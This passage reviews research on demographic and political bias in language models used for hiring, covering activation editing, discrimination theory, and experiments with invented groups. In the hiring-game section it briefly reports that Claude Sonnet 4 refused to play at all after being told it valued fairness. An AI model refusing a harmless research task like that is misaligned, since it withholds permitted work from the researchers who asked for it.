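Since the explanations didn't show why college mattered, Karvonen and Marks looked at the models' activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer. Models often represent a concept as a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across these numbers. The researchers looked for a direction that distinguished Black people from White people, then removed differences along it, a method called affine concept editing.

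They found the direction using a separate set of short, invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, written by a language model for an earlier study. At each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, then calculated:

d = (r(Black) − r(White)) ÷ s

u = d ÷ (length of d)

Here r(Black) and r(White) are the two averages, and s contains the standard deviation of each number in the list. Dividing by s stops the numbers that vary most from dominating the result. The second step scales the direction u to length 1.

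The next formula finds the midpoint between the groups along this direction, and the last one moves an activation v to that midpoint:

b = ½ × (r(Black) · u + r(White) · u)

new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

The product v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Subtracting b gives its distance from the midpoint, which the formula removes. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit to every word at every layer, and did the same for a gender direction.

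Suppose a layer has only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average is (6, 8) for texts about Black people and (0, 0) for texts about White people. The difference has a length of 10, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 10 and 0 along this direction, and the midpoint b is 5.

A résumé that names Howard produces the activation (10, 5). Its position along the direction is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, which is 5 beyond the midpoint. The edit subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), and leaves (7, 1). The same résumé with Georgetown produces (4, −3), whose position is 0. The edit adds (3, 4), which also gives (7, 1). The rest of the model then receives the same numbers for both colleges, so it can't treat them differently.

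The edit can leave other differences in place. If the Georgetown résumé had produced (4.8, −3.6) instead, its position would still be 0, but the edit would give (7.8, 0.4). The model could still respond to the difference between (7.8, 0.4) and (7, 1).

In their study of conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues also changed activations, but by pushing them a fixed amount towards a chosen group. Moving all activations to the midpoint aims to make the groups indistinguishable along the direction. Karvonen and Marks also tried setting the position to zero, which worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

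### Gaps and abilities after the edit

The table shows the college gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions against bias. Positive numbers favour Howard and Morehouse, and negative numbers favour Georgetown and Emory. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Model | College gap before | College gap after | MMLU before → after |
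|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +2.4 | +0.3 | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | +2.6 | +1.0 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | +7.6 | −2.2 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +7.6 | −1.0 | 79.9% → 79.8% |

Karvonen and Marks report that across all their tests, including those with names, the average gap after the edit was typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. With one of the four instructions, however, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured Georgetown and Emory by 4.5 points.

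Mistral's interview rate fell from 62% to 51% for Howard and Morehouse but only from 54% to 52% for Georgetown and Emory, roughly as one would expect if the edit removed an advantage.

The results for Gemma-3 12B are harder to explain. Its rate rose from 50% to 70% for Georgetown and Emory, but also from 58% to 68% for Howard and Morehouse. Raising the lower group to the level of the higher one would have increased the overall rate by only about 4 points, but it rose by about 15, so the edit must have changed something besides the difference between the colleges. The model also lost almost 4 points on MMLU. For both reasons, its results are weaker evidence about race than Mistral's.

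### Race, prestige and the topic of the text

Karvonen and Marks derived the directions from scenarios that signalled people's race without using these colleges, yet editing the models along those directions nearly closed the college gap. This is the main evidence that the models responded to race. It supports the view that the models represent the college line partly in the same way as other signals of race, and that this shared representation affects their decisions.

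Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region or academic focus. Region is the least likely explanation, because each pair of colleges includes one in Washington and one in Atlanta. Prestige would probably favour Georgetown and Emory, which generally rank higher among US colleges.

Models tend to reward prestige. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, found that four models scored otherwise identical candidates about 0.3 points higher out of ten with a degree from MIT than with one from the University of Guayaquil. When GPT-4.1-nano invented academic CVs for *Prestige over merit* (2025), it gave people at prestigious institutions more publications and citations, and gave them tenure far more often. Prestige may therefore have hidden part of an advantage for Howard and Morehouse in the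 college experiment.

*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) found no measurable difference in GPT-4o's scores between historically Black colleges and the highly prestigious Ivy League universities. The college may have had no effect on the scores, or higher scores for prestige may have cancelled out higher scores for historically Black colleges. Comparing colleges of similar prestige, as Karvonen and Marks tried to do, makes the result easier to interpret.

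The edit could also have removed some of the effect of prestige. In the two-number example, suppose the first number represents prestige and the model's decision depends only on that number. If two résumés differ by 1 in prestige, their activations differ by (1, 0) before the edit. After the edit, their first numbers differ by 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The edit has removed 36% of the prestige effect because the race direction overlaps with prestige.

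Comparing two predominantly White colleges that differ in prestige would be one way to check for this overlap. If the race edit left the gap between them unchanged, then it probably did not close the original gap by removing prestige. Editing along directions unrelated to race would be another useful comparison, especially for Gemma-3 12B.

Even if the direction represents race, it may describe the topic of the text rather than the applicant, as in the conversations about miso soup. A model might favour an applicant who belongs to a Howard alumni network because it rates efforts to support Black professionals highly, without inferring the applicant's race. Researchers could compare a line listing this membership with one saying that the applicant had installed software for Howard. Both lines mention the college, but only alumni membership is good evidence of the applicant's race.

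Arcuschin and colleagues used languages to try to separate the effect of an applicant's implied identity from that of a useful skill. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, so they tested four other models with Spanish, French, German and Mandarin. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed them by −2.5 to 2.0 points. Mandarin raised the rate by 5.5 points for Gemma-3 12B, but by no more than 2.5 points for the others.

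Spanish helped more than French or German, which a general preference for language skills would not explain. This suggests that ethnic associations matter, though Spanish is also more useful to many American employers. The evidence is tentative because each test used only 200 pairs and none of the effects passed the full statistical procedure.

### Perceived competence

If a model infers an applicant's race, it isn't clear how this changes the decision. The model might rate members of one group as more competent, which would be a form of statistical discrimination, or it might favour a group without changing its estimate of competence. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) looked for the first possibility in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

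They wrote sentences suggesting expertise, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others suggesting a beginner. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave an expertise direction, e. They then calculated an expertise score for each new text:

expertise score = h · e ÷ (length of e)

Here h is the activation at the last word or punctuation mark of the text. A higher score means the activation lies further in the direction associated with expertise.

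Fuentes and Mueller first tested this on 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations, adding a sentence about the user such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm a developer". A relevant occupation usually raised the score, which suggests that the score measures something like perceived expertise. Race, gender and income also affected the score in some cases. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. Stating the user's occupation generally reduced these differences.

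The researchers also measured the reading level of the answers, using formulas based on sentence length and word difficulty. Reading level varied with the user's income but hardly with race or gender. They conclude that tests of a model's output can miss biases in how it represents people.

They next tested hiring, using the IT résumés from Karvonen and Marks with names that suggested race and gender. To see whether perceived expertise affected the decision, they steered the models along the expertise direction, towards or away from treating the candidate as an expert. The table shows the share of candidates the models would hire.

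| Model | Pushed away from expertise | No change | Pushed towards expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Changing the activations along this direction can affect hiring decisions, though steering Gemma-2-9B towards expertise had no effect. It is less clear that the models normally rely on expertise. Accepted candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than rejected ones in the Gemma models, but slightly lower scores in Llama. Steering Llama towards or away from collaboration and adaptability also changed its decisions. The directions for many of these qualities were similar, so steering towards "expertise" may partly steer the model towards a generally favourable view of the candidate.

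Fuentes and Mueller also built a direction for hiring from the difference between relevant and irrelevant résumés. Pushing Llama away from it reduced the hiring rate from 95.3% to 2.7%. But they had chosen where in the model to measure this direction by finding where it most increased "Yes" over "No" on 20 of the IT résumés, so its strong effect on hiring is partly a result of that choice.

The evidence that identity affects perceived competence in hiring is much weaker. According to the main text, representations that influence hiring differ between demographic groups, but the appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or scores. For Gemma-2-2B, the average expertise scores of the four groups ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The experiment therefore doesn't show a hidden bias in hiring, although the work questions showed some differences between groups.

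These results don't rule out a gap in hiring rates between groups. The margin of error for each group's rate was up to 9 points, and the prompts contained little beyond a job title and a résumé. Karvonen and Marks found small gaps with prompts like these and larger ones only after adding details about the company.

The two studies therefore don't show that identity affects hiring decisions through a single mechanism. Karvonen and Marks found evidence that a representation related to race affects interview decisions, while Fuentes and Mueller show that changing a representation of expertise can affect hiring. A direct test would measure the expertise scores of the Howard and Georgetown résumés before and after the race edit. If the Howard résumé scored higher and the edit removed the difference, perceived competence would plausibly link the college to the interview decision.

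## How the amount of information about a candidate changes bias

A model may link a college or a hobby with a group but give that link little weight because the rest of the résumé gives so much information about the person. A standard economic account of how much employers rely on a candidate's group predicts that some kinds of bias shrink as information about the individual improves.

### Weighing the individual against the group

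Suppose an applicant scores 80 on an imperfect test. If the employer believes that people in the applicant's group average 70, some of the score was probably luck, and the best guess lies between 70 and 80:

estimated ability = w × individual signal + (1 − w) × believed group mean

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the quality of the signal:

w = variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of the signal's error)

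Both variances are within the group. The formula applies Bayes' rule to bell-shaped distributions. If the standard deviation is 10 for ability and 5 for the test's error, w is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. If the error's standard deviation is about 15, w falls to about 0.3. The table shows the estimates for two applicants who both score 80 but belong to different groups.

| Quality of the signal | Believed group mean 70 | Believed group mean 60 | Gap |
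|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.8 | 78 | 76 | 2 |
| w = 0.3 | 73 | 66 | 7 |

The gap is always (1 − w) times the difference between the believed means. With a cut-off of 70, the second applicant gets an interview under the good test but not under the poor one. This is statistical discrimination, and better information about individuals limits it even when the believed means are wrong.

The signal can also be noisier for one group. If a model has little information about foreign universities, a first-class degree from one of them moves its estimate less. Suppose both groups average 65 and an applicant from each scores 80. The estimate is 77 when the weight on the applicant's own score is w = 0.8, and 69.5 when w = 0.3, so the applicant with the unfamiliar degree is rated lower even though the groups have the same average.

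In taste-based discrimination, which the economist Gary Becker described in 1957, the employer prefers one group regardless of any beliefs about ability. More information about a candidate doesn't reduce this bias. If the employer takes 5 points off every applicant from the other group, the deduction remains even when w reaches 1 and the group mean no longer matters.

Training could attach a fixed bonus or penalty to a group, even though a language model has no evident dislike of working with anyone. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compares pre-trained models with instruction-tuned versions of the same architecture. The pre-trained models showed small demographic effects, while the tuned models showed much larger ones, favouring women and Black candidates and penalising disabled candidates. A bonus learned during tuning would behave like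 a taste, although tuning might also have made the models more likely to act on beliefs they already had.

The formula assumes that the employer knows the applicant's group. When a model has to infer it, extra text can widen the gap between applicants before narrowing it. If the résumés of the same two applicants reveal nothing about their groups, the model uses a mean of 65 for both, and at w = 0.3 both get 69.5. Adding hobbies that reveal the group with 90% confidence but nothing about skill changes the means to 69 and 61, and the estimates to about 72 and 67. Adding a good work sample that raises w to 0.8 brings the estimates back to within 2 points of each other. The effect of extra text therefore depends on whether it reveals more about the applicant's ability or group.

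### Why hiding the group can leave a gap

Hiding group membership may not fix a problem that comes from the group mean. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows why, using lending as the example.

Reich imagined a lender who wants to be fair and removes education, along with other sensitive characteristics, from its data. Reich then used a US Census survey to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities in 2016 from only three facts recorded two years earlier: assets, debt and monthly income. At every cut-off, a lender using these scores would have been less likely to approve people with no more than a high school education than people with more, even among those who did go on to pay.

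Suppose two people both have a true ability of 80, but one is from a group that averages 70 and the other is from a group that averages 60. An imperfect file captures only part of the gap between a person's ability and their group's average, which is 10 points for the first person and 20 for the second. If the file captures 80% of the gap on average, the first person's expected score is 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 78 and the second's is 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 76. If it captures 30%, the expected scores are 73 and 66. These scores match the table above, even though the scorer here never learns which group anyone belongs to.

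Reich's general formula has the same shape as the first one:

expected score = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × true ability

Here γ is the share of the variation in ability that the file captures. The derivation assumes that the groups really differ in average ability and that the file accounts for all of that difference. Neither assumption is certain in hiring, where the measure of "ability" may be a manager's biased rating.

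A correspondence audit would miss this gap, just as it would miss the one in the name-deleting system that Gaebler and colleagues describe. The gap disadvantages people who are as able as others but whose files look weaker.

Reich proves that when groups differ in their average outcomes and predictions are uncertain, qualified people in the lower group can have an equal chance of approval only if the group makes up a larger share of those approved than of those qualified, or if the predictions for it are more accurate. Reich calls the second option "affirmative information". In the example, raising γ from 0.3 to 0.65 for the lower group alone gives its member an expected score of 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 80 = 73, the same as the other applicant's. It also lowers the expected score of a weaker member, with an ability of 50, from 57 to 53.5. The strategy therefore helps the group's qualified members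 rather than the group as a whole, and the lender can profit from it by making fewer mistakes.

If an employer deletes everything that correlates with a group from résumés like the anonymised ones in Singapore and Sydney, it will also delete evidence of ability, and γ will fall.

### Removing the criminal-record question

The best-known test of this in human employers concerns criminal records. Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about convictions on application forms, a policy called "ban the box" after the tick-box it removes. Supporters hoped it would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested the policy's effect in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018).

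Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 invented online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans on asking applicants about criminal records took effect there. The applicants were young men seeking entry-level jobs. Their names suggested that they were Black or White, and Agan and Starr randomly gave some of them a felony conviction. Many companies had never asked about records, so the bans did not affect them, and they served as a comparison group to account for other changes over the period.

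Employers that asked about criminal records called back applicants without one 63% more often than applicants with one. Before laws banned the question on job applications, White applicants to companies that asked it received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After those companies removed the question, White applicants received 43% more.

In the formula, the ban removed part of the individual signal but left the name. Employers who could no longer see who had a record seem to have guessed from race, and they probably exaggerated the difference between groups. As a rough check, if employers treated each group as a mix of people with and without records, called back each type of applicant at the old rates, and assumed that no White applicant had a record, they would have had to assume that about 65% of Black applicants had one to widen the gap from 7% to 43%.

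Hiding information can help or hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Ban The Box?* (Patty and Penn, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which workers decide whether to acquire skills, knowing how employers will judge them. In the model, removing the box can help both workers and employers, hurt both, or help one and hurt the other. When employers can judge skills very precisely, removal helps the disadvantaged group if most people in the population have the opportunity to become qualified, and hurts it if few do. Agan and Starr's result is therefore evidence about particular employers and jobs, and may not hold in a different labour market.

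The bans are also only loosely comparable to a model reading a résumé. They hid a fact about the individual and left race visible, whereas anonymisation removes the name and leaves most facts about the individual. A closer parallel is a system that reduces a résumé to a short summary but keeps a strong cue to the candidate's group. Résumés also rarely mention criminal records, so if a model makes assumptions about convictions from a name, it can already do so whatever the application form asks.

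### Shorter and longer résumés

The formula gives a simple test for models. When a résumé is shortened, a gap that comes from beliefs about ability should grow, while a gap from taste should stay the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *JobFair* on ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet.

The researchers took 300 real résumés without names, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and made three versions of each: one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with neither. They split the text into passages and kept either a random 10%, 40% or 60% of them or the whole résumé. The models scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions of each résumé, with 1 as the best rank. The rank gap is the male version's rank minus the female version's, so a positive gap favours women.

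With full résumés, seven of the ten models significantly favoured women in at least one industry, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all three. Wang and colleagues then fitted this equation for each model:

rank gap = α + β × log(number of words)

They treated β as measuring statistical bias and α as measuring taste-based bias. In eight models, β was not significantly different from zero, so they classed the bias of these models as taste-based. Claude 3 Sonnet had a β of −0.066. If the logarithm is natural, its gap in favour of women falls from about 0.29 with 50 words to 0.14 with 500, as statistical discrimination predicts. Llama 3 8B had a β of +0.038, and on the same assumption its gap goes from about −0.02 to 0.07. Statistical discrimination wouldn't explain a gap that grows as information is added.

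The test does not fully support the label "taste-based". The researchers ran about 100 tests and so required a p-value under 0.0005, a threshold that a modest trend could easily fail to meet. α is also an odd measure of taste, because it is the predicted gap for a one-word résumé, while taste should be the gap that remains when information is plentiful. And ranks show which version won but not by how much, while the theory is about the size of the gap. On the raw scores, none of the models showed a significant difference between men and women.

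A longer résumé may also fail to correct a model's belief about a group. If a model assumes that women are more conscientious, 500 words about jobs and degrees won't correct that any better than 50 would, unless they bear on conscientiousness. The pattern across industries may reflect beliefs like this. Five of the models were significantly harder on men in healthcare, where women hold 65% of jobs worldwide, and a plain preference for women would not obviously depend on the industry.

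The method can detect statistical bias when it is strong. When Wang and colleagues varied how far applicants lived from the job, or whether they had worked in the past year, the gaps in GPT-4o's assessments clearly changed with the length of the résumé. This makes it more believable that the gaps for gender stayed flat.

Results from other experiments are mixed. In the Bocconi study, screening bias persisted with more detailed prompts, which looks more like taste-based discrimination. Fuentes and Mueller found that differences in perceived expertise shrank when they stated a user's occupation, and this looks more like statistical discrimination. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a model matched freelancers to projects from profiles that listed skills, daily rates and working arrangements, and it gave minimal weight to gender and ethnicity. The formula predicts this for informative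 profiles, but an unbiased model would do the same. We would need results from sparser profiles to distinguish the two explanations.

### A hiring game with invented groups

In all these tests, the models already had biases about real groups. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would form biases about invented groups. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026.

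They adapted a game that Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of Toma City, whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens, one person from each village applies, and the player picks one. The player then learns whether the hire was a good fit and earns a point if so. The 20 jobs fall into four classes by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors are high on both, lawyers on competence, childcare aides on warmth and janitors on neither.

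Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this. Any way of choosing earns 36 points on average, so sorting the villages into different jobs doesn't change the player's expected score.

The player knows only each applicant's village, so w is zero in the formula and the estimate is the believed group mean. The player forms that belief from little evidence, because forty hires spread over four villages and four classes of job make only two or three per combination. If a player tried each of the 16 combinations once, one or two would fail by chance. A player who avoids hiring Aimas as doctors after such a failure never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake.

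Wu and colleagues measured segregation with an index based on entropy:

segregation = 2 − average over groups of H

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of a group's hires in each class of job. If every Weki becomes a janitor, H is 0 and the Wekis contribute the maximum of 2. If half become janitors and half childcare aides, they contribute 1. If they are spread evenly over the four classes, they contribute 0. The index measures whether groups do different jobs, but not how many jobs each group gets.

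| Who made the choices | Segregation |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| Average of the main models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because 40 hires never divide perfectly evenly. The human figure comes from 200 of the 1,310 people in the original experiments, and each model played 30 games per prompt. Newer and larger models segregated more than older and smaller ones from the same family, although the newer models do better on a standard test of social bias. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the researchers also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which again segregated more than their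 predecessors.

Bai and colleagues programmed simulated players with a well-regarded strategy for such games, and they segregated the groups too, so the segregation should not be blamed on poor reasoning. When nine in ten hires succeed, a player has little reason to try someone new. When the success rate was 10%, the models explored more and mostly segregated less. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, scored 0.31 when asked to reason first, though still 1.23 when it answered directly.

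Wu and colleagues also gave each village a class of job at which it really was best, with success rates of 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the best village 26.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, and they did no better after 80. This is weak evidence about the models, because telling a 90% success rate from a 75% one reliably takes about 100 hires from each group, and the game allows a handful.

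### Feedback or training

In the game, models form stereotypes from feedback during the task, whereas most of the résumé experiments measure stereotypes that models learned in training. The main evidence that the game's stereotypes formed during the task is that they changed from one game to the next, so Tufas might be doctors in one and janitors in another. On a measure of how much a group's jobs differed between games, the models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47.

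The researchers also replaced the villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that Americans associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash segregated these applicants heavily too, with scores between 1.21 and 1.52. But each group got much the same jobs in every game. The measure of difference between games fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, which suggests that the models were mostly reproducing associations they already had.

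The separation isn't perfect for the invented groups. To check for existing associations, Wu and colleagues ran 400 single decisions per model and prompt, without feedback. The segregation scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, which they took to mean that the models had no existing associations, because random assignment scores 0.25. But that benchmark is for 40 decisions, and 400 spread evenly over the villages would score only about 0.02 by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score when it answered directly, and its patterns in the full game were also unusually stable, at 0.30. The names alone may have influenced it, or it may have picked some villages so rarely that their scores are unreliable.

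Most screening software gives a model no such feedback. The model reads each résumé separately, and the employer may not know for a year whether a hire worked out. The game is closer to hiring with an agent that keeps a memory of past hires and how they performed.

### Fairness instructions, a bonus and personal details

The researchers tried three appeals to fairness. One added "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions, another told the model that it valued equality and fairness, and the third described Toma City as a place that values diversity. They sometimes reduced segregation, but not nearly as much as a fourth change, which paid for variety. (Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play at all after being told what it valued.) For each hire, the mayor now paid an extra

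bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + earlier hires from the same group in that class of job)

Hiring the first Tufa in a class of job earns a bonus of 1 point, which falls to 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. With a 90% chance of success, hiring from a new village is worth 1.9 points on average, compared with 1.4 for hiring a second Tufa. With this bonus, all the models except Gemini segregated less than random assignment would, and less than people who were offered the same bonus.

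The bonus works by changing which choices score best, so its effect is not evidence that the models dropped the inferences they had made about the villages. When groups really do differ in the jobs they suit, the bonus also rewards the model for making worse matches. An employer could copy it only by having the model take account of each applicant's group, which anonymised screening tries to prevent.

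Adding personal details tests the effect of better information more directly. The model placed refugees in Canadian cities, and the refugees came from four very small peoples from Russia, chosen because models were unlikely to have stereotypes about them. When the model was given only each person's group, segregation was again high. The researchers then added details about each person and measured how much segregation fell on average.

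| Details added | Average fall in segregation |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that relevant details reduce bias more than irrelevant ones. That holds for the pairs, but the shape of a tattoo reduced bias as much as age did. The weighting formula doesn't explain this, because the researchers assigned the details at random and none gave the model a better signal of who would do well. More likely, the details gave the model something other than ethnicity to generalise about. If it generalises that graduates settle well in Toronto, it will pick graduates of any ethnicity, and the ethnic groups end up mixed.

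The index would record this as an improvement because it tracks only ethnicity. But the model could be sending everyone over 50 to the same region based on two or three early results. Scoring the same games for segregation by age and education would show whether the extra details had reduced stereotyping or moved it to another trait.

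## Political leanings inferred from non-political details

Applicants rarely state their politics on a résumé, but they often mention where they live, what they studied and what they do in their free time, all of which correlate with how people vote. Models can also assume a person's politics with almost no evidence. For example, when models invented people from personality tests, they made most of them centrist or progressive. Most hiring audits have tested race or gender, so there is much less evidence about politics, and little of it concerns decisions.

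### Party from posts about other subjects

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B to guess the party of people on two websites. On Debate.org, 3,511 debaters had named their party in their profiles. Reddit users don't name theirs, so the researchers sampled about 1,000 people with upvoted comments in the forum r/Conservative and about 1,000 with upvoted comments in r/democrats. They collected up to 100 recent comments by each person, left out any from those two forums, and combined each person's comments in each remaining forum into a single text.

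For every text, the model had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Guessing would give an F1 of about 0.5. The researchers called a text "general" if its debate or forum belonged to any of 22 categories other than politics, such as religion, cars or music.

Given one general text, GPT-4o inferred political leaning only a little better than guessing. On Debate.org, it scored 0.619 without any labelled examples, about the same as a simple classifier trained on them (0.612). It did better when it was more confident. Across all texts, its F1 rose from about 0.5 where it was least confident to above 0.8 where it was most confident. The researchers therefore took a majority vote of its predictions on each user's highest-confidence texts.

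| GPT-4o on general texts | One text | Pooled by user | One text, after filtering | Pooled, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.608 | 0.670 |
| Reddit | 0.606 | 0.799 | 0.578 | 0.722 |

Pooling helps because errors in separate texts partly cancel. If a model classifies 60% of texts correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote is correct 68% of the time with five texts and 85% with 25. The Reddit users had about 23 texts each and the debaters about six, which may be why pooling helped much more on Reddit. Real errors aren't fully independent, since a model may mistake a Democrat who loves pickup trucks for a Republican in several forums.

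The last two columns of the table show what happened when the researchers tried to remove political content from the general texts. This check matters because the science category included r/climateskeptics, the society category included r/MarchAgainstNazis, and the health debates included abortion. The filter was a classifier that scored only 0.67 on Reddit at telling political texts from others, so it must have missed some political texts. The drop from 0.799 to 0.722 therefore probably understates how much the model relied on open political talk, although part of the drop may come from having fewer texts to pool after filtering.

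Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's pooled score was 0.750 for politics, 0.742 for religion, 0.698 for science, 0.687 for health, and lower still for sports, music, fashion and films. GPT-4o did better in categories whose language resembled political debate and in those that shared more users with politics.

To find which words went with confident guesses about politics, Lee and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts containing each word. The average was high for "Tesla" in car forums, "boomer" in entertainment forums and "Taylor Swift" in music forums, and low for "car", "foods" and "space". Democrats used "Taylor Swift", "EV" and "Rivian" (a maker of electric trucks) much more often than Republicans did. Both groups used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, so in those texts the model must have judged from what the person said about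 these issues. A high average doesn't prove that the model relied on the word itself, because a post that mentions Tesla may also complain about Elon Musk.

A résumé is a single document and gives a model much less information than a Reddit history. The hobbies it lists also tend to fall in the categories where the model did worst. The people in the study were committed partisans, and the model couldn't answer "neither", whereas many applicants support no party. The model would therefore probably do worse on applicants than it did in the study, unless the employer also collects their social media posts, which Veldanda and colleagues suggest hiring software could do.

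### Votes from a demographic profile

A résumé does usually give the applicant's education, location and occupation, and its dates suggest an age. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, tested whether facts like these are enough to reconstruct an election. They took 3,880 people from a representative Czech survey and described each one to four OpenAI models in Czech, using ten facts. One was a man of 43 who had not finished secondary school, lived in a village near Beroun, worked full time and had little interest in politics. The models estimated how likely each person was to have voted in the 2021 parliamentary election, and for which party. Each person then added to a party's total:

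weight = P(person voted) × P(person chose the party, given that they voted)

The best models' vote shares differed from the official results by an average of about 2.5 percentage points per party, similar to the error of the final pre-election polls. The election took place before the models' training data ended, so they may have learned the result in training instead of inferring it from the profiles. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, its average error was 0.5 points.

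How the predictions varied between people is better evidence. Education and age had the largest effects, which is consistent with research on Czech voters. In GPT-4o's predictions, people likely to vote for the centre-right coalition SPOLU were also likely to vote for its ally PirSTAN, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation between PirSTAN and the populist party ANO was −0.81. A separate survey that followed voters through the campaign found the same divide, with many people moving from PirSTAN to SPOLU and almost nobody moving between PirSTAN and ANO.

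A model can estimate a group's political split correctly without being right about each individual. Suppose 1,000 people split evenly between two parties, and a model mislabels 200 supporters of each. It still counts 500 supporters for each party, which is correct, but it is wrong about 400 people. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance of supporting either party would also get the totals right, without telling anyone apart. Neruda and colleagues do not claim that models are accurate about individuals, and they cite benchmarks in which models simulating surveys got only 30% to 40% of individual answers right.

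The totals are accurate only if the errors are also balanced. If the model mislabelled 200 supporters of one party and only 100 of the other, its total would be 400 to 600. Neruda and colleagues cite earlier work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers matched the survey averages, but nearly half of the statistical relationships behind them differed significantly from those in the human data. A pollster can tolerate individual errors that cancel out, but a job applicant is affected only by the guess made about them.

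Models can also use these associations without being asked about politics. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that models were more likely to shift their answers to factual questions towards a conservative worldview for older users and a liberal one for younger users. This matches how age groups tend to vote in many countries. The finding doesn't show that the models inferred each user's party, since they could have learned the link between age and answers directly.

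### Exaggerated party positions

A model that guesses an applicant's party may go on to assume what the applicant believes. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether models exaggerate the views of Democrats and Republicans. The idea comes from research on human judgment, which found that people overestimate how common a trait is in a group when the trait is distinctive of that group. The measure of distinctiveness, called representativeness, is a ratio:

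representativeness = P(trait | group) ÷ P(trait | comparison group)

About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, more than five times the worldwide rate of less than 2%. Red hair therefore comes to mind when people picture someone Irish, even though about nine in ten Irish people don't have it.

The researchers used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. One asks people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (the government should provide health insurance) to 7 (people should buy it privately). Another asks where they would place each party. The researchers put the party question to six models, 20 times each, and measured exaggeration with a number γ. For Republicans, who tend to give the higher answers, the formula is:

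estimated position = actual average + γ × (Republican average − Democratic average)

The estimate is accurate when γ is 0 and overshoots by the full real gap between the parties when γ is 1. The table applies each average γ to a made-up question on which Democrats average 3.5 and Republicans 4.5.

| Who made the estimate | Average γ | Estimate for Republicans (actual 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 4.9 |
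| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 6.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 6.2 |

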